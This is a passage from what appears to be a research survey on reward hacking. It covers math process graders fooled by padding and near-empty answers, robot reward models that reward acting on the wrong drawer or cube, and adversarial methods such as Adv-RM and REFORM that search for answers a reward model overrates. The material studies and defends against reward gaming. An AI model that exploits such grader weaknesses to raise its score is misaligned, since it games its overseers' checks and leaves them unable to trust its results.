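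Shihab and colleagues, who derived this formula, tested three changes that should not affect a solution's correctness: padding, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding confident phrases such as "clearly". They applied the changes to 4,687 solutions and scored them with five graders, averaging each grader's step scores. For each grader, they measured how far the correlation between score and correctness dropped and how often a score rose by more than 10%. As a control, they asked a general language model whether each solution was correct.

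| Grader | Original correlation | Drop from padding | Drop from reordering | Drop from confident phrases | Scores raised by padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 47.6% |
| Skywork 8B | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 38.8% |
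| RLHFlow 8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9% |
| General language model | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | not reported |

RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores correlated only weakly with correctness even before the changes. Among the others, Qwen and DeepSeek were most sensitive to padding, and Math-Shepherd and Skywork to reordering, so a test that used only padding would rank them differently from one that used only reordering.

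Shihab and colleagues also inserted neutral filler as a random control. It lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, about a tenth of the drop from padding or reordering. A developer who tested Math-Shepherd only with filler would have missed its sensitivity to both. But confident phrases lowered the correlation by 0.011, no more than filler did, so a deliberately designed change does not always reveal more than a random one. The comparison covers only one grader, and the paper gives no result for its second control, random reordering, so it is unclear whether deliberate reordering lowers the correlation more than random reordering does.

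Qwen was weak to padding, although extra words hardly changed its scores in the earlier perturbation test. The two results are not directly comparable, because Tiwari and colleagues made existing steps wordier and took the lowest score, while Shihab and colleagues added new steps and took the average. A test result therefore applies to a grader only with the rule used to combine its scores, and a developer who changes that rule before training needs to test again.

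Padding can also be exploitable without lowering the correlation. If every solution receives the same proportion of added steps and all added steps score the same, each new score is the old one multiplied by a constant plus another constant, so the correlation doesn't change. A policy that pads only its poor solutions still gains, because their padded scores are compared with the unpadded scores of other solutions. The share of scores that rise is closer to what a policy would exploit, though Shihab and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

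### Robustness to rewording and best-of-n results

There is some evidence that robustness to perturbation carries over to optimization for reward models that score whole answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to the answer pairs in RewardBench. The changes range from typos and paraphrases to distracting instructions, and all are meant to leave the ranking of the two answers unchanged.

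In the mathematics pairs, the result always appeared in a box in the correct answer and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Of seven reward models that output scores, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores and compared it with one trained in the standard way. The paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on the original pairs in all four categories (66.4% against 70.6% on difficult conversations, for instance) but more accurate on the altered pairs in three of the four. When the researchers used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, or fine-tuned a policy on the answers it had picked, the paraphrase-trained model led to better outputs, with a win rate of up to 59%.

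In this case, the perturbed test predicted which reward model was better to optimize against, and the original test did not. But the comparison involves only two reward models, and the language model that judged the outputs had also written the training paraphrases. Neither method trains a policy over many rounds, so the result provides little evidence about failures that appear only after hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

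### What the perturbations caught and missed

Static tests had given some warning about the Qwen grader. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that on PRMBench, whose errors GPT-4o inserted, it accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones. They prove that such false acceptances limit best-of-n. If a grader accepts every correct answer and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, and the policy is right with probability $p$, the success rate for large $n$ approaches

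$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With $p = 20\%$ and $\alpha = 69\%$, the limit is 27%. A grader that rejects some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one has a limit of 100%. The 69% is a rate for single steps, so the calculation is only an illustration for whole answers. The formula also treats $\alpha$ as fixed, but it changes during reinforcement learning.

The gradient search flagged the smaller Skywork grader, which training then exploited, but did not flag Qwen, which training exploited faster. Two graders are too few to estimate how often a search and a training run agree.

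Qwen's scores changed little when the question was missing, which was the closest sign of its particular failure. A grader that scores a solution almost as highly without the question probably depends little on whether the text answers anything. But all eight perturbations kept a complete solution, so none resembled the answer that training found.

A simple perturbation test could have included this case, because cutting a correct solution off after its first sentence requires neither an optimizer nor access to the grader. Lee and colleagues did the equivalent with robot videos. The difficulty was thinking of the test, but Cheng and colleagues had already described near-empty answers in 2025. A test designer who had read reports of earlier training runs would have known to try it.

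## Robot experiments with ordinary and wrong-object failures

The near-empty solutions that exploited the mathematics graders were easy to recognize once training had produced them. Robots trained on learned rewards can fail in a way that is harder to notice, by carrying out the instructed action on the wrong object. This failure can become more common even as their success rate rises.

### Where visual reward models get their failures

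A visual reward model scores a robot's attempt at a task using camera images and a written instruction. RoboReward, from Lee and colleagues, scores a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). Robometer, from Liang and colleagues, estimates at each frame how much of the task is done and how likely the robot is to have finished. Both teams combined real failures with failures created from successful videos.

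RoboReward's real failures come from RoboArena, a set of policy evaluations on one type of robot in which people scored each attempt. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes in RoboReward's test set, but some of those attempts succeeded, so real policy failures make up less than 35% of the test set. The other episodes are successful demonstrations, which Lee and colleagues either left unchanged or turned into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. The headline score averages the error over many robot datasets, and RoboArena's weight in that average, calculated from the published errors, is only about one in 22.

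This weighting affects which model looks best. On the whole benchmark, GPT-5 ranked third of 22 models with an average error of 0.81 points, and the small open model Qwen3-VL 4B ranked sixteenth with 1.03. On RoboArena, GPT-5 did worse than the small model, with an error of 1.03 against 0.93. RoboArena covers a single robot platform, so the source of the failures may not be the only reason for this reversal.

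Robometer's dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including failed attempts by policies. The model trains partly by comparing two videos. The worse video may be a real failure, a video of another task, or a partly reversed copy. The code creates the mismatched and reversed examples during training, so their share depends on how often it samples them.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of adding real failures. They used Kendall's coefficient to measure how well the final scores reproduced the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation.

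| Training data | Simulated tasks | New real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only, no failed attempts | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, still no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Comparisons that needed no failed attempts brought most of the improvement in the real scenes, but the larger gain in simulation came from the failed attempts, which numbered 1,929 against 1,709 successes.

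Liang and colleagues used RoboReward's scores to train a real robot arm. Although RoboReward had been trained on changed instructions, it often gave the maximum score to attempts that picked up the wrong object. The scores also determined when an attempt ended, so these attempts ended early and the training reinforced the mistake. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward's scores, compared with 85% with Robometer's.

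Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts predicts the results of training with it, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. Most of the reward models they compared were the same model at different stages of training, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between poor reward models and good ones. On a real arm, training with RoboReward raised success from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another, while training with the less accurate Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 raised it to only 10% and 45%. These experiments measured success rates and did not count how often each kind of failure occurred.

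### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues counted wrong-object failures in their CriticHack experiments. A simulated robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If it doesn't, and the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt is a *wrong-object failure*. The labels come from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the reward model doesn't receive.

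The experiments used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. It had learned from demonstrations, with no earlier training on a learned reward. The researchers then trained it with PPO to raise Robometer's estimate of the chance of success in the last frame. In control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer actually opened, and everything else stayed the same. They tested every policy on the same 512 simulated episodes. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of them and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

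| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer position | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 points in the control runs. The Robometer and control policies ended at nearly the same KL distance from the initial policy, so a difference in the amount of optimization can't explain the gap. The definition of failure doesn't explain it either, because the gap remains when every attempt that pulled the upper drawer out is counted, including successful ones. By that count, the rise was 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the true drawer position.

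The published recipe rewards progress at each step and treats the task as done when the estimated chance of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, but only 73% of successes did.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second initial policy and cabinet layout and compared each episode before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced attempts in which little happened, so a developer watching the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

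Stronger optimization can also lower the success rate. In a simplified version of the experiment, the policy's parameters stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 noise patterns the policy started from. In two runs, the GRPO algorithm concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns. Out of 128 test attempts, wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107 and successes fell from 22 to 8.

The researchers then ran the policies from the main experiment on a physical Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row below covers 120 attempts, and the trained policies come from three runs per reward.

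| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer position | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two rewards differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. All the training was in simulation, so this confirms that the learned behaviour carries over to a real arm. Robometer made the same mistake on real camera images, although nobody trained a policy on those scores. On videos of the initial policy's physical attempts, it gave average scores of 0.59 to wrong-object failures and 0.34 to successes.

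### Why Robometer looked accurate

On the initial policy's simulated attempts, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.850. It was 0.914 for ordinary failures but only 0.539, barely above chance, for wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind, so the wrong-object failures, 72 of the 424, had little effect on it. A test set without them would have made Robometer look better than it was. In this case, the initial policy's attempts already included the mistake that training would amplify, but averaging concealed it.

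Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, but both score above the overall mean, so by the reweighting formula both should become more common under weak optimization.

To find out how Robometer uses the instruction, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 stored attempts with different instructions and the same images:

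| Instruction | Mean score when the middle drawer opened | Mean score when the upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer recognized that the robot was opening a drawer but did not reliably detect whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward had the same weakness. When prompted to check for an open top drawer, it gave 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to attempts that opened the top one.

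Researchers often create failures by pairing a video with an unrelated instruction, such as a drawer video with an instruction about a cup. Robometer would pass such a test almost perfectly, but changing one word in the drawer instruction, from "middle" to "top", exposes the fault without training a policy. Robometer's training included mismatched instructions, but two tasks drawn from a million varied trajectories usually differ in much more than one object's name, so a model can probably distinguish most of them without using that name. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

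### Predictions for a stacking task

The drawer results could have been specific to drawers, so Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second task before training on it. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or a similar red, sat nearby. Half of the policy's demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked, and the policy chose a cube largely by its position. When the robot stacked one cube, it left the other behind, so stacking the decoy meant not stacking the target.

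The prediction therefore depended on which of the two received the higher Robometer score. With the similar red decoy, Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. The figures for the mixed decoys are averages over both colours.

| Target's position and decoy | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, target stacks | Predicted rise in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before and after |
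|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, similar red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second, similar red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First, red and blue mixed | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Rewarding real success in control runs eliminated decoy stacks even in the first arrangement. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model and policy thus gave good or bad results depending on how the cubes were arranged.

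The rule used for the drawers, comparing a failure's score with the overall average, would have predicted more decoy stacks in the second arrangement, but they disappeared. Most initial attempts stacked nothing and scored low, so decoy stacks scored above the average of 0.34. In the mixed arrangement, a separate calculation for each colour predicted more stacks of the red decoy, but the researchers reasoned that the policy would learn one preference for position and apply it to both colours. A developer using this method has to know which outcomes the policy can substitute for one another.

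### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that needs one round of attempts by the initial policy. Someone labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and the reward model scores it. The check flags the reward model if wrong-object attempts have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with. It used 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, at most about a tenth of a training run.

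The check was correct in all nine cases where the researchers applied it to full training. The learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true reward in each of the five cases the check flagged, and no more in the other four. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training and the other two for Robometer drawer runs that were already complete. The nine cases are not independent, because four start from one drawer policy and four from one stacking policy, so the evidence covers only two simulated tasks.

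The check does not predict how large the change will be. For the Robometer drawer runs, reweighting the initial attempts to match the measured gain in score predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, but the actual rise was 10.2 points. For another reward, the same calculation predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points. In the simplified drawer experiment, the rise in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap in mean scores, but only 0.10 with the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures. Both correlations come from just five runs.

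The check also requires someone to name the failure in advance. If the researchers had not thought of the wrong drawer, those attempts would have been grouped with ordinary failures, and the group's low average would have hidden them. The check cannot catch mistakes that first appear during training, because they are missing from the initial policy's attempts. It also needs labels. A simulator can supply them automatically, and a person can watch a few hundred videos of a physical robot, but a learned reward is supposed to spare people from labelling every attempt in a training run.

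### Removing the credit for the wrong object

When the check flags a reward model, gentler optimization only delays wrong-object failures, because they rose steadily with distance from the initial policy. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they restored the scene at each of the eight frames, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the images again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer when the instruction did not name it, the new images showed that drawer closed.

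On the drawer task, the repair lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by only 1.9, similar to the results of training on the true drawer position. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the repaired policies pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts and succeeded in 18.3%.

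Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, ruined the training. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer by more than that. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded only 25 times in 512.

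The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore past states. It also hides side effects from the reward model, so a robot that opens both drawers gets the same score as one that opens only the middle drawer. A developer who has a labelled set can also train a separate success classifier. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 attempts, including some by policies already optimized against learned rewards. Using this classifier as the reward for the second initial policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

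### Perturbed replays and fresh policy failures

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares perturbed attempts with real policy failures as training data. Its method, CureWM, improves world models, which predict what will happen if a robot takes given actions. The researchers did not train a policy to score highly on these predictions, so the study contains no failures found that way. In one simulator, they used predicted values to choose among candidate actions, but task success did not clearly improve.

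The researchers took successful demonstrations and altered the robot's actions from a chosen moment onward, for example by loosening its grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. They used several levels of severity and ran every altered sequence to see whether it failed. Of the 822 replays in their main training set, 580 still succeeded. On a physical arm, where they used only the stronger alterations, 33 of 140 replays succeeded.

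Labelling all 822 replays as failures made the model worse at separating successful actions from failed ones. On new replays, the average gap between its predicted values for the two was 0.103, compared with 0.282 when the labels were correct. The model trained on wrong labels would have looked better in a test on the training failures alone, because it gave a value above 0.5 to only 10.3% of them, against 16.9% for the model trained on correct labels. But it predicted low values almost everywhere, averaging only 0.147 for successful actions in training.

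To compare the two sources of failures, Xu and colleagues ran the original policy 8,000 times. It failed only 238 times, mostly on two of the ten tasks. They then trained one model with 140 of these failures and another with 140 failed replays, using the same number of failures per task for both. Both models also received the 580 successful replays and the original data, which already included 300 policy failures.

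| Added to the original data | Failed replays valued above 0.5 | Mean value, failed replays | Mean value, successful counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| 140 policy failures, 580 successful replays | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| 140 failed replays, 580 successful replays | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

Training on the policy failures lowered the model's predictions for successes almost as much as for failures, while training on the failed replays lowered mainly those for failures. This may be because each replay shares its opening actions with a success, so the model can learn which change caused the failure. None of the policy failures began with exactly the same action as a success from the same starting state.

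But the test used new replays altered in the same ways, which gave the model trained on replays an advantage. The comparison therefore doesn't show which kind of data would be better for recognizing a policy's own failures.

The benefit was uneven even among the replays. The full version of CureWM raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip, from 0.57 to 0.78 for an early release and from 0.41 to 0.72 for a tilted wrist. The AUROC hardly changed for overshooting the object, letting it slip in transit or shaking during contact. The model also wrongly predicted failure for 68% of the successful attempts with a tilted wrist, up from 35%.

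When Xu and colleagues left either weak grips or early releases out of training, the model still improved somewhat on the type of alteration it had not seen. When they left out tilted wrists, it improved slightly on one set of tilted-wrist failures but got worse on another, where the share of failures it assigned a value above 0.5 rose from 58% to 70%.

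## Searches that set out to fool a reward model

Someone making failed replays has to choose the alterations, such as a weaker grip or an early release. A search guided by the reward model's scores can find failures that nobody has listed. The gradient search on mathematics graders did this by inserting tokens into existing solutions. Other methods train or steer a language model to write whole bad answers. Their developers mainly want training data for better reward models, but their experiments can also be used to compare the failures an attack finds with those an ordinary optimizer reaches.

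### How Adv-RM trains an attacker

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced a method called Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, the target $r_1$ and a second model $r_2$, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A language model writes answers, and reinforcement learning gives it this reward:

$$\begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

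The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the initial policy's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second model counts far more than a high score from the target. They had considered rewarding any disagreement between the two models, but both might give an answer a high score and differ only in how high.

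After training the attacker, the researchers keep only those of its answers that score above the threshold and on which the two models' disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Each of these becomes the rejected answer in a new preference pair, and an ordinary answer with an above-average score becomes the chosen one, so nobody has to label anything. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

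Some evidence supports treating strong disagreement as a sign of low quality. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with a gold model's score among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers, so small disagreements barely predict quality.

Without the threshold, the success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to zero, probably because the attacker could get a high reward by writing answers that both models scored low. Weighting the two models equally lowered the rate from 93% to 16%, and skipping the filter lowered it to 73%.

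### Attacks compared with an over-trained policy

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. An attack succeeds by the standard criterion if the target prefers the attacking answer to another answer and the gold model prefers the other. By the strict criterion, the target must also score the answer above average while the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. These are the success rates on held-out prompts:

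| Source of the bad answer | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping words for synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Reply to a different prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Over-trained policy | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

The new styles included Shakespearean English and satire. The perturbations failed even though the researchers generated at least 50 altered answers per prompt and kept those that fooled the target most. Adv-RM needed only four attempts. Synonym swaps sometimes reversed a close ranking, but they never produced a very bad answer that the target still scored highly.

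The over-trained policy had learned from the target's scores alone for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. Most of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The attack showed that the target would give high scores to terrible answers to every prompt, but ordinary training rarely produced such answers.

The two objectives explain much of this difference. Adv-RM rewards the attacker mainly for a low score from the second model, which usually means a bad answer, and requires only an above-average score from the target. In one comparison, the attacker's answers scored about as highly on the target as ordinary answers did. Optimization would therefore soon replace such answers with higher-scoring ones, and the initial policy would rarely write them anyway. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier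 work that reward hacking mostly exploits superficial features of meaningful text, although attacks can also succeed with meaningless text.

The low figures for the over-trained policy apply to one reward model and 150 training steps. With the Qwen mathematics grader, by contrast, training led to a serious failure that the gradient search had missed. The strict criterion also does not count small losses of quality, even if they affect every answer.

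### Three large reward models judged by people

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people compared 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded by the standard criterion, with these people as judges.

| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Over-trained policy | Adv-RM |
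|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. Successful attacks on one reward model are therefore a poor test of another.

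The results also depended on the judge. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70B model, but the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool language-model judges too. If so, an experiment that uses such a judge as the true reward would miss many of these failures.

### What retraining on the attacks achieved

Training the reward model on the attacker's failures made ordinary policy training more stable, even though ordinary training rarely reached those failures. With real preference data, policies trained against an Adv-RM reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a standard one. In the gold-model experiment, the best score improved only a little, and the main benefit was that scores fell less after the peak.

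The score on RewardBench, a static benchmark, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, with small losses on easy conversations and safety and gains on difficult conversations and reasoning. The researchers had used RewardBench to select checkpoints of their reward models, which may have brought the two scores closer together. A developer choosing between these reward models by benchmark score would have had little reason to expect such different training runs.

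About 1,000 attack examples gave the best final policy. Larger amounts made it worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar to each other. A third round of attack and retraining would have added little. The two rounds tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours, because the process trains three reward models and three policies (two of which are attackers) instead of one of each.

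It is unclear why training on failures that a policy would rarely produce helps so much. The new examples may teach the reward model to give lower scores to unfamiliar text in general, including the milder oddities that the policy does produce during training. Bukharin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Randomly mismatched replies

A method that needs much less compute came close to Adv-RM in the same comparison. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model on replies drawn at random from other prompts, to stop it relying on features unrelated to the prompt. For example, if 80% of the chosen answers in the data are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer answer.

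For each prompt, the method adds the chosen and rejected replies from two other prompts. A reply written for the prompt always beats an added one, and two added replies tie. Each original pair can supply 14 new comparisons, eight with a winner and six ties. A long, well-formatted reply to another prompt now loses to any reply written for this one, so length and formatting predict the winner less well.

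In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this raised a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Policies trained on its preferences also raised their win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that corrects for answer length. Bukharin and colleagues found training with Adv-RM more stable, but called RRM a strong baseline and noted that developers can combine the two.

Random failures can thus be useful training data even when testing on them reveals nothing. In the attack comparison, replies to other prompts never fooled the target, so a test made from them would have given it a perfect score. Training on them probably helps by weakening the link between style and reward, which also affects the scores of on-topic answers.

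The labelling rule assumes that even a rejected reply suits its own prompt better than a reply borrowed from another prompt. This can fail when a prompt asks for dangerous instructions and the rejected reply provides them, because the rule still ranks that reply above a harmless one borrowed from another prompt.

### Steering an answer with the reward model's own score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid both a second reward model and a separate training run against the target. Their method, REFORM, steers a language model as it writes. To produce a bad answer that scores too high, it starts with a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ that learned from reversed preferences. This policy proposes its five most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the token $t$ that maximizes

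$$r(x, y_{<i}, t) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{bad}}(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the unfinished answer, and the second keeps the text fluent. A reward model learns from complete answers, so its score for a fragment is only a rough guide. REFORM produces a good answer that scores too low by starting with a policy that follows the original preferences and steering it toward low scores.

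In one example, the user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, and the reward model scored it −1.2. The model gave 2.1 to the dataset's rejected answer, which explained how to manipulate the market.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with a language model that altered answers without consulting the reward model, either at random or by changing named attributes. Both alternatives were about as good as REFORM at finding bad answers that scored too high, but they failed to find good answers that scored too low. REFORM found more of the overrated bad answers when it could choose among ten or more tokens, but its text became less readable.

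Bad answers that score too high usually cause more trouble during optimization than good answers that score too low. Training favours high scores, so it can make the bad answers more common. It also makes the low-scoring good answers rarer, but this does little harm if the policy has other good answers that score well. Random perturbation therefore did well in this experiment at finding the error more likely to cause trouble, although finding such answers does not show that a policy would learn to write them.

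Low scores for good answers are a serious problem when they affect every good answer to a prompt. If every refusal of a dangerous request scores below a response that gives the requested instructions, training will teach the policy to comply. A low score for a clumsy refusal is much less worrying if a well-written refusal scores highly.

Some of REFORM's "good" answers are also debatable. For a prompt requesting a harmless prank with a shampoo bottle, REFORM generated a rambling refusal that scored −3.6 and counted it as a good answer scored too low. The evaluation mainly checked whether an answer was as harmless as the original, so a useless refusal could pass.

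Pathmanathan and Huang retrained the reward model after adding variants of the 5% of training pairs on which it had the lowest loss. This enlarged the dataset by about 10%, while their version of RRM made it eight times as large. On average, the retrained model was more robust than RRM to added length, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, although it did not improve on capital letters alone. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs per dataset, these differences could be due to chance.

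Policies trained with the new reward model were slightly less harmful and no less readable, even though the reward model had learned to tolerate garbled text in good answers. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to optimization staying close to the initial policy, which doesn't write such text. If they are right, ordinary training would also seldom reach many of the odd answers that the search found.

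Random edits can also become an attack if a search chooses among them by score. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected answers by adding typos and by deleting, repeating or swapping words. At each of up to 512 steps, their search scored up to 256 edited versions and kept the 16 with the highest scores. They warn that a smaller search can make reward models look more robust than they are. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Training against a combination of several gave broader protection and reduced reward hacking when they used the reward models to train policies.

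### Attackers with an answer key

In mathematics, an attacker can check whether its answers are wrong without relying on a second reward model. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, did this with grade-school problems. A small verifier, a reward model for solutions, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger language model then earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when it played the "helpful" prover and incorrect when it played the "sneaky" prover. Each round trained a new verifier on solutions from the initial model and the earlier provers.

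Attacks generally needed more training steps in later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth round. One attack was ordinary optimization, in which a prover maximized the verifier's score. It counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Training on deliberate deceptions therefore also made overoptimization harder.

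Kirchner and colleagues also tried the reverse, training verifiers on failures from ordinary optimization. The provers in this version maximized the verifier's score without being told to be right or wrong, and the next verifier learned from their correct and incorrect solutions. Later verifiers usually resisted ordinary optimization for longer, but only sometimes became more resistant to sneaky provers. In this experiment, training on failures found by sneaky provers helped against ordinary optimization more reliably than training on ordinary failures helped against sneaky provers. The evidence comes from a single set of easy problems, and the researchers did not tune every version equally.

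When the attacker's reward put being wrong ahead of being convincing, successive verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding the mistakes. If a test is built from one attacker's output, a reward model might likewise pass it by recognizing the attacker's style.

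*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) applies a similar game to single steps of reasoning. A generator rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and a process reward model judges the result. The generator gets 1 point if the reward model accepts a wrong step, 0 if it catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. Automatic checks of the algebra, numbers and units determine whether the step is wrong. Half of the reward model's training steps are correct, and the rest come from current and past versions of the generator.

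The generator's mistakes became subtler during training. In a problem about rolling a die whose faces change, it first miscounted the odd numbers. Later, every line of its arithmetic was right, but it averaged two probabilities without weighting them and got 1/4 instead of 2/9.

Reinforcement learning with the resulting grader raised the share of MATH500 test problems solved by Gemma-3-12B, a language model, from 76.8% to 86.8%. Training with a process reward model built without an attacker gave 83.0%, and rewarding only correct final answers gave 80.0%. However, the training reward also included a check of the final answer, so the experiment does not show whether the grader would have withstood optimization on its own scores alone.

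The generator could find only some of the possible failures. Each rewritten step had to be between half and twice as long as the original and differ from it only moderately. These filters keep the mistakes plausible, but they exclude the near-empty answers that earlier policies learned to write when trained against graders of reasoning. The generator also seems to have been poor at producing steps that apply a theorem under the wrong conditions. The grader accepted some of these steps, including one that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term.

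### Errors that both reward models share

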